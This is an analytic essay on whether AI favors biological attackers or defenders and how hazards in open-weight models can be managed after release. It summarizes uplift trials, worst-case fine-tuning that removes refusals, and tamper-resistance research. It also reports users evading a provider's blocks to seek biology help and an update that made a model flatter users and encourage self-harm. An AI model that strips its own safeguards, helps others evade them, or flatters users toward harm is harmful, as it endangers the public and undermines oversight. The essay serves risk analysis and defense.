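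A clever design does not by itself make a vaccine available quickly. Researchers at the University of Washington used computers to design the protein particle in SKYCovione, a South Korean COVID-19 vaccine. South Korea approved it in June 2022, 900 days after the virus's sequence became public and a year and a half after the first mRNA vaccines.

AI could save more time by helping developers avoid candidates that fail. War on the Rocks reports that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. Developers can therefore test far fewer designs, although a protein that binds to its target may still fail as a medicine. CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine looked promising in early tests but showed only 48% efficacy in a large trial in 2021, and the company abandoned it. A model that had predicted that result could have saved CureVac more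 than a year.

Better predictions would help less when many companies are working on the same disease. If five vaccine candidates each have an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Raising each candidate's chance to 60% increases that to 99%. For a neglected disease with only one candidate, the same improvement raises the chance of getting a vaccine from 40% to 60%.

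AI might also shorten trials by forecasting where infections will rise. If researchers recruit in places where twice as many people are falling ill, they wait half as long for enough cases. In the earlier example of a 30,000-person trial, the wait would fall from two months to one. But the FDA's two-month safety follow-up would still apply, so the trial would finish no sooner unless the agency accepted a shorter one.

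Better manufacturing can save time after a vaccine is authorized. AI could help engineers find conditions that produce more vaccine per batch, or formulations that stay stable in an ordinary refrigerator. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, doubling the yield might have given Americans nearly 60 million doses by the end of October instead of fewer than 30 million.

Work done before an outbreak may save the most time. AI could help researchers choose a prototype vaccine for each dangerous virus family and test it in people years in advance. If regulators accepted those results for a related new virus, developers could skip much of the early testing. Testing the prototypes would still require human volunteers and funding.

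Britain plans to use AI for some of these steps. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will first focus on detecting threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's half consists of computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, while Anthropic's consists of model credits, access and technical support.

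The lab is still a plan and has no results yet. Its agreement to work with Britain's medicines regulator could be valuable, because regulators decide which tests a developer may shorten. Company credits can pay for computing but not for nurses, trial volunteers or factory equipment. The public money could pay for these, but £100 million would cover only about two late-stage trials at the price CEPI agreed to pay for the trial of Moderna's bird influenza vaccine.

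## Does biology favor the attacker and computing the defender?

The relative ease of attacking and defending, which scholars of international relations call the offense-defense balance, depends on how hard the attack is as well as how fast the defense is. Vaccines are slow and many software patches are fast, but that difference alone doesn't show that biology favors attackers and computing favors defenders. AI may change both the difficulty of attacks and the speed of defenses.

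### A dispute about publishing a language model

The comparison became part of the AI debate because of GPT-2, a language model that had little to do with biology. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full weights, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. The company released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway, that secrecy gives little protection and that defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

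Shevlane and Dafoe worried that these arguments suited software flaws better than AI. Their framework for deciding whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders starts with counterfactual possession, which is whether someone would get the knowledge without the publication. Publishing does less harm if attackers would have the knowledge anyway. The other factors are whether each side can understand and apply the knowledge, whether an effective solution exists, how many people will look for one, and how much it costs to distribute the solution.

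A publication most helps attackers who fall between world-class experts, who could discover much of the knowledge themselves, and people with no training, who couldn't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability a "Goldilocks zone."

By these tests, publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders once the maker has had time to write a patch. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, and automatic updates spread the patch with little effort. Publishing some other kinds of knowledge helps attackers more. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbor defend against one.

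Biology is a mixed case. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing research on how to make a virus does less for defense if the virus is hard to vaccinate against. But they added that the prospect of an effective treatment within a reasonable time could be a reason to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned about AI for a different reason. AI can imitate people, so it can exploit social habits that are hard to change. Thieves had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a voice they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples were fake voices and fake text, so the argument about bio-capable models combines two parts of their paper that they had kept separate.

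### From research papers to model weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied the framework to the release of weights. They concluded that open AI favors offense more than open software does. Users can disable a released model's safeguards, and researchers may struggle to repair a flaw because nobody fully understands how the models work. Developers also can't make people who have downloaded a model switch to an improved version, and attackers have a reason to keep the old one. They, too, called their conclusion tentative, because the balance varies with the model, its use and which parts the developer releases.

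Most of these reasons concern flaws in the model, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether defenders can fix whatever an attacker exploits. An unsafe model is less dangerous if everyone has clean air and a working vaccine, but without those protections, patching the model does nothing for people who are already infected.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes a stronger claim about biology. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that microbes can spread widely before anyone can deploy countermeasures, and that life is harder to repair than to break. A treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. He expects software to help both sides but to leave defense "later and weaker".

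Sotos also offers a calculation. If N people are each able to end civilization and each has a small probability P of doing so in a given year, the median time until it happens is about

0.69 / (N × P) years.

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million probability per year, the median is 231 years. When Sotos instead assumes 180,000 people, roughly the number of scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, the median falls to less than four years.

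Sotos acknowledges that both inputs are assumptions. With the larger number, civilization would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving the 11 years to the end of 2026. Its survival doesn't prove him wrong, since we could only observe an outcome in which we survived. But a world with so many able and dangerous people should also have seen a good number of failed or smaller attacks with engineered germs, and few if any have come to light.

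In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues use the offense-defense balance to judge open release. They would let a dual-use technology spread widely if it favors defense, but not if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is part of a broader argument that governments should treat advanced AI much as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology. The paper calls on states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects, keep dangerous models and AI chips away from terrorists, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

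Hendrycks and colleagues put biology in the restricted group because cures take longer to develop than new threats, and germs multiply in the meantime. But they also include attacks on power grids and water systems, because owners patch those systems so slowly. Their classification therefore divides computing itself, grouping old industrial controllers with the human body and leaving Chrome outside the restricted group.

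RAND, an American research institute, published a more detailed comparison in 2025, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, by Aveggio and colleagues. According to Turner (2025), who summarizes it in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the RAND researchers found four asymmetries that favor attackers and one that favors defenders:

| Asymmetry in biology | Who benefits | Does it also occur in computing? |
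|---|---|---|
| Germs spread faster than vaccines arrive | Attacker | Partly: worms are faster, but so are many patches |
| An attack costs far less than a defense | Attacker | Often, though copying a patch is nearly free |
| Attackers choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders must prepare for all | Attacker | Yes, with software flaws |
| Attackers can fail and try again | Attacker | Yes, and trying again is usually easier |
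| Defenders have more money, equipment and open access to science | Defender | Often, though not at small organizations |

The last column is not RAND's, but Turner also begins by observing that cyber attackers need only one overlooked flaw. Most of the asymmetries therefore can't explain why biology would favor attackers more than computing does. The clearest differences between the two fields are the speed of the remedy and the cost of copying it.

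Two of the biological asymmetries are also weaker than they look. Most of the 1,500 pathogens don't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, and clean air protects against many of the airborne ones at once. And a failed attempt can harm the attacker, who may fall ill or go to prison.

### Slow defense is only part of the risk

A slow defense makes a successful attack worse, but the overall danger also depends on how often people try and how often they succeed. If A is the number of serious attempts a year, s is the chance that each succeeds and H is the average harm from a success, then

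expected harm per year = A × s × H.

Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to start a pandemic, each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and each successful attempt kills ten million people on average. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, although in about 99 years out of 100 nobody succeeds. If only one person a year tries, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, even though vaccines are just as slow.

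Faster vaccines reduce H, police work and deterrence reduce A, and DNA screening reduces s. Halving any one of these three factors halves the total, so a country with slow vaccines can still lower the total by reducing A or s. AI could raise A by making an attack seem achievable, or raise s by helping people carry it out. It could also lower H by speeding up the response.

Nobody has good estimates of A or s for biological attacks. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI could do far more damage.

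Aum had also tried biological weapons, but those attacks killed nobody, even though the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Their failure is evidence that s was low. The attempts are also evidence that some groups are willing to use such weapons, and if Aum failed for lack of expertise, AI might supply some of it. Aum used anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, which don't spread between people, so the case is a poor guide to H for a contagious virus.

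The balance also depends on who is attacking. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* measures it as the attacker's cost compared with the defender's, and argues that this ratio applies only to a particular conflict and aim. In its example, a hypothetical country has a contagious weapon but doesn't use it for fear of infecting its own people. If its neighbor builds an impenetrable border wall, the attack becomes more attractive because the disease is less likely to come back. Fear of infecting their own people would not restrain someone who wants the disease to spread everywhere.

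The Course Correct describes some defensive technologies as promising, especially in biology, but argues that their supporters neglect the institutions that investigate threats and manage relations between states. It quotes Amodei as saying that attack has the advantage over defense in biology but that future technology could conceivably change this.

Governments can deter attackers only if they can identify them. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported from an April workshop that many people expect any use of biological weapons to be covert, which would make quick detection and attribution central to deterrence. The center concluded that most of the necessary technology exists but that governments haven't combined it into a working system. Even a good system would mainly deter states and others who fear punishment, and might do little to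 stop a person who is prepared to die.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

The best public evidence on how AI changes s comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

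Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the experiment used only a harmless virus. The main test was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

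Models helped more with parts of the work. 68.8% of people with models succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

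Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices do this work, but much weaker evidence about smaller effects. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If A and H are large, a doubling matters even when almost everyone still fails.

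In the earlier example of 100 attempts a year, multiplying s by 1.4 would add 40,000 expected deaths a year. The full range of the estimate would give anything from 26,000 fewer deaths to 162,000 more. These figures show how much can depend on an effect that this trial was too small to measure. They aren't forecasts, because the inputs are invented and a student's success at a laboratory exercise isn't the same as an attacker's.

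An actual attack would be harder than the trial in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But attackers could work for longer than eight weeks and use better models, since developers have released several generations of models after the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

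AI has a much larger effect on work that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure isn't directly comparable to Hong's 1.4, because it measures accuracy on computer tasks rather than success in a laboratory. Still, the two studies suggest that hands-on work was a real obstacle for novices in 2025. That obstacle would shrink if AI became better at guiding people through hands-on work or directing automated laboratory equipment.

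Both studies focus on novices, who may be the wrong group to worry about most. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone probably begins with people who have some training, since they can already do part of the work but not all of it. Hong and colleagues note that experts can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't do. A model that helps an undergraduate only a little might therefore help a trained biologist more. But trained biologists are far less common than untrained people, and trained biologists who would want to cause an epidemic are presumably rarer still.

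### Does more investment help attackers or defenders?

AI greatly lowers the cost of finding software flaws for both sides of a cyber conflict, which is like a large increase in their budgets. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models to study the effect of both sides investing more. They found that, for attacks that exploit flaws defenders haven't found, growth in investment helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high.

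A small example shows why. Suppose a program has five serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. The defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^5.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
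|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 5% |

At first, better searching for software flaws mostly helps the attacker, because the defender still misses most of them. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker few to exploit. AI could therefore make software less safe for some years and much safer later, even if it isn't designed to favor either side.

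The example assumes that everyone installs every patch immediately. Suppose 9% of machines never receive one, like the long tail in Qualys's repair records. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker's chance of getting into a randomly chosen machine rises from 5% to about 13%. Even perfect searching by both sides would lower it only to 9%, the share of machines that are never patched.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the most powerful AI models are becoming expensive to run. Defenders might not be able to afford to check all their systems with them, while attackers can concentrate on a few. The report also predicts that AI will carry out entire attacks at machine speed.

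The cost argument is strongest for programs that a single company writes for itself. It is weaker for browsers and common open-source components, where one search and one patch can protect millions of users. The cost per user is then tiny, even if the search is expensive.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI may change cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it favors attackers or defenders. Events in 2026 fit that conclusion, since defenders used AI to find thousands of flaws and at least one attacker apparently used it to develop a zero-day exploit. VulnCheck confirmed few attacks on flaws that researchers had found with AI, but its count excludes any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

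Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is hard to apply to biology because finding a threat is less likely to lead quickly to a fix than it is in software. A programmer who finds a flaw can usually write a patch, but discovering that a virus is dangerous doesn't protect anyone, and publishing the discovery may help an attacker before a vaccine exists. More searching alone may therefore never make defenders safe.

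Investment in defenses that work against many germs at once, such as clean air and respirators, could still give defenders the advantage in biology. But AI can't speed up equipping millions of buildings nearly as much as it speeds up a search for software flaws.

### What each side has to assume

People who doubt that AI makes biological attacks much more dangerous can accept everything Sotos says about slow defenses and still think that few people will try, that almost all of them will fail, and that models won't change this much. The trial by Hong and colleagues and Aum's failure support this view. But it assumes that newer models won't help people overcome the obstacles that defeated novices in 2025, and that the lack of past attacks is a good guide to future risk even though a single success could do enormous harm.

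Those most concerned need only assume that models give real help to at least a few people who want to cause mass harm, and that the average harm is large enough to outweigh the low chance of success. The slowness of vaccines supports the second assumption. The evidence for the first is thinner, because Hong and colleagues didn't find a clear increase in success at the core laboratory work, and accuracy on computer tasks doesn't prove that someone can build a working weapon. Estimates like Sotos's don't supply the missing evidence, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on the numbers he assumes.

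A person could also support the release of models that are good at hacking while opposing the release of models with dangerous biological capabilities. Only this position requires computing and biology to differ. Its supporters have to show that defenders will gain more than attackers when flaws become easier to find, and that the harm to systems nobody can patch will stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the second claim for power grids and water systems. If they are right, slow repair is also a reason to restrict models that could attack such systems, and the case for treating biology differently has to rest on the greater harm a pandemic could do.

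## What can be done if a biological hazard is found after a model's weights are released?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show why open models are harder to manage. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month, and it cannot undo that release.

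Premise 4 of the argument about open-weight models is that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. This is almost certainly true of the copies themselves. Many of those 3 million downloads are probably automated repeats, but one surviving copy is enough to keep the model available. It is less clear how much a developer gains from being able to recall a model, and how much protection can stay with the weights when they are copied.

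### What a developer can still change

If researchers discover, a year after a model's release, that it gives dangerous help with biology, the developer's options depend on where the model runs.

| Response | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Covers every user's next request | Covers only users who choose to run it |
| Restrict accounts | Developer can suspend users or check who they are | There are no accounts |
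| Examine logs | Developer can look for earlier misuse | Developer has no logs |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses access | New downloads become harder, but old copies still work |
| Publish a safer version | Developer can move everyone to it | Each user decides whether to switch |

Releasing a safer version of the model works much less well than a software patch, because attackers have a reason to keep the old one. Most ordinary users would eventually switch, since newer models tend to be better at everyday tasks.

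Withdrawing a hosted model can be quick and complete. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

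Even after a company withdraws a dangerous closed model, people keep the answers they have already received, and some may have used them to train their own models. Another developer may also release a similar open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The company may therefore gain less than a year by withdrawing its model, unless developers of open models hold back too.

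### What a host can see

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked possible biological misuse of its Claude models. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in biology and six other areas. The biology section has five case studies, according to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

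The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a case from May in which a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The company says it also shared intelligence with authorities and other firms where appropriate.

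A grant application about chikungunya is not in itself evidence of bad intent, since vaccine developers write them too. Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions, their countries or most of the germs, partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended. It could tell from their requests that they were hiding something, but it could not observe their laboratory work. The five cases also don't show how many others the company missed.

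Still, the developer of an open-weight model would have seen none of this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could make the disclosure partly because its models run on a closed system that it oversees. The researchers it banned could continue their work with a downloaded model, and no company could read their requests.

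A company that hosts a model may notice a worrying pattern of requests before anyone is harmed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that with open weights, the danger may become clear only after a major misuse. But outside researchers can study an open model far more closely than a closed one, so they may find a weakness that a host's own staff would miss, though they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

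### How a hazard can surface late

A test before release measures what testers could get a model to do with the methods they had, and better methods may come later. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts and access to a web browser. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Any extra training a technique required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model that narrowly passes a safety test could therefore fail the same test a year later, even if nobody has changed its weights.

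People can also change the weights. Someone who wants to cause harm could train a copy on more biology, but the hazard could also arise by accident. OpenAI's researchers note that a model could gain dangerous skills as a by-product of training for general science. A company that adapts an open model for drug research and publishes the result might not think to test it for those skills.

A model may also become more dangerous when it can operate other software. Biologists use specialized programs to predict the shape of a protein or design a new one, and these programs usually take some expertise to run. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could manage the first steps of using such tools, which could lower that barrier. Those steps are far from producing a finished design, and the researchers call for targeted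 tests of what agents can design. But the model and the biology program may come from different developers who each tested only their own product.

Finally, scientists may discover something that gives old knowledge a new use. Computer processors had contained the Spectre security flaw for more than 20 years before researchers found it. Similarly, a model may contain facts about a family of viruses that seem harmless until someone publishes the finding that connects them, and no test before release could have caught this hazard.

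### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers can anticipate some hazards by trying to make their own model dangerous before they release it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They made a version that no longer refused dangerous requests, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and let it browse the web. OpenAI did not release this version.

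The researchers compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio ran additional tests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
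| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining unexpected experimental results | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, even after the additional training. OpenAI also found that other open models already scored the same as gpt-oss-120b, or close to it, on most of the tests, and it released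 the weights.

This was a much more serious test than asking a finished model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, but it had two main weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. All the tests also used written questions, which may not predict how much a model would help someone working in a laboratory.

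Comparing each new model with existing ones can also hide a large total increase when many developers do it. If each release scores four points higher than the best open model before it, no single release looks like a large step. After five releases, the best score has risen by 20 points, and nobody can recall any of the five models.

Few developers test even this much. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, according to Transformer. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four testing practices the paper recommends, and most followed none.

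### Tests after release

By 2026 open models had advanced well beyond gpt-oss. Researchers at RAND, led by the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, evaluated several of them and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step toward an attack. In the 2025 trial with novices, nearly all the participants failed at the laboratory work.

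The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cyber and biology tasks and compared it with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

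The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a slightly milder conclusion. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, which suggests that it did block some. The two organizations probably asked different questions. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than other Chinese open models to prompts designed to trick it, but noted that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless.

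CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. By then, OpenAI had been treating its main new models as High in biology for several months as a precaution. CAISI's rating covers general ability, so it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 would reach the same level in biology. If GLM-5.2 does reach that level, anyone can now download the kind of model that OpenAI's test was meant to rule out, and the reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't apply to it.

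### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer who can't control a model after release can try to keep it from learning dangerous material during training. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, is the best-known test of this approach. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on tests of that subject but about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

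The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, could withstand less than a tenth as much. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

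OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and cut several collections of biology data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty from half a collection. Casper and colleagues think the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and complain that developers often don't publish how much they removed. They conclude that leaving out a whole field of science seems to last better than leaving out a narrow topic.

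It is also uncertain how well filtering works on larger models. Gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may be able to infer missing facts from related ones. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, calls filtering promising but notes that researchers have tested it only at relatively small scale.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. The model then adds less than it would if it already knew the material, but it can still explain what it is given. Developers can filter out only what they know to be dangerous, so filtering offers little protection against a hazard that depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

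In 2025, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers took the same approach, leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. As they intended, the released model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. Other researchers later found that further training on the missing kind of data restored some of the model's ability on such tests, though on one it still did only a little better than guessing. Public databases contain many viral genomes, so the omission makes misuse harder but not impossible.

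### Making a model resist tampering

Developers can also train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. To measure this, researchers keep training the protected model and count the steps until the dangerous ability returns. A protection method called TAR withstands hundreds of steps, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such a count applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. In 2024, a group led by Princeton researchers re-examined TAR and a similar method and found that small changes to the attack could make the safeguards fail much sooner.

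Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can make this harder but can't prevent it. That could still be useful if it makes the work too difficult for most people. But the Forum post argues that AI agents are reducing that difficulty, because they can do more of the engineering for someone who lacks the skill.

A larger problem is that one person who strips a model of its safeguards can upload the result for everyone else to download. Thousands of modified text models without safeguards are already online, according to Casper and colleagues. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove would stop most individuals from removing it, but it would protect the public only if nobody who could pay that much removed it and shared the result. Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever be able to build truly tamper-resistant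 safeguards.

### Hosting platforms, cloud providers and licenses

Z.ai had more control over its next model before releasing it. In August 2026 it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to find a biological hazard, but a developer can still cancel a release during such a delay. After release, it depends on other companies and governments.

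Most people get open weights from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face, which can take a model down. This makes a dangerous model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted them publicly without Meta's permission. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A developer who has deliberately shared a model with millions of people would have even less chance of removing it.

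Many people use open models through cloud companies that run them as a service. If a hazard is found, these companies can filter requests, keep logs or drop the model, just as a closed developer can. This could stop many people who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves. It would do little to stop someone who runs the model on their own machine or a rented one, because a cloud provider can't easily see what a rented machine is doing. A single data-center chip is enough to run gpt-oss-120b this way.

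Licenses mainly restrain people who are willing to obey them, and they will not deter someone prepared to start an epidemic. Some licenses forbid using a model to develop weapons, which gives cloud companies a reason to cut off a customer. But The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license. This license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so Z.ai has given up the legal right to object to how people use it.

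### Export controls and newer models

The American order that led Anthropic to switch off its models would not have stopped people from using weights that were already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting the most advanced models did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since it is hard to train new models or run the largest existing ones without them. But chip controls affect whole countries over several years, so they are a poor way to stop one person from using one model.

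In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie sets out four classes of measures the United States could take against dangerous Chinese open models. She would allow nearly all of them only after the government finds the risk unacceptable, for example through standardized tests. That would avoid needless restrictions, but the tests would have to come before a model's release to do much good.

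Old models also fall out of use, but this makes people safer only if defenses improve in the meantime. Suppose an open model doubles someone's chance of carrying out an attack compared with using a search engine, and a later open model triples it. The old model then adds nothing, but the danger has grown. If developers instead stop publishing dangerous models, the old one may remain the best available to an attacker for years.

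### Defenses outside the model

Since nobody can repair every released copy of a model, the most useful response to a hazard found after release may be to strengthen the other obstacles to misuse. If researchers learned that a released model could help someone disguise a dangerous DNA sequence, they could privately warn the companies that screen DNA orders, as Microsoft's researchers did in 2023. A patch to the screening software would then protect against that misuse of any copy of the model, at least where DNA suppliers had installed the patch.

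RAND (2026) proposes a strategy of nine such measures, including safeguards for open models, screening of customers and products, early warning of outbreaks and ways to identify an attacker. RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several would be much less effective if the United States acted alone. A developer can publish weights in an afternoon, so if these defenses aren't ready when the hazard is found, the model may be in use for years before they are.

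## How does slow biological defense change the case for releasing weights?

An open model may be in use for years before defenses are ready, but it does extra harm only if it helps someone do something they couldn't have done without it. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what closed models, search engines and textbooks already pose. Slow defense gives people more time to exploit that added risk, but doesn't create it.

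### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk. They adapted it from threat modeling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst should:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
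3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The slowness of vaccines matters mainly in step 5. It can make an added risk much more serious, but it isn't a substitute for the evidence needed in step 4.

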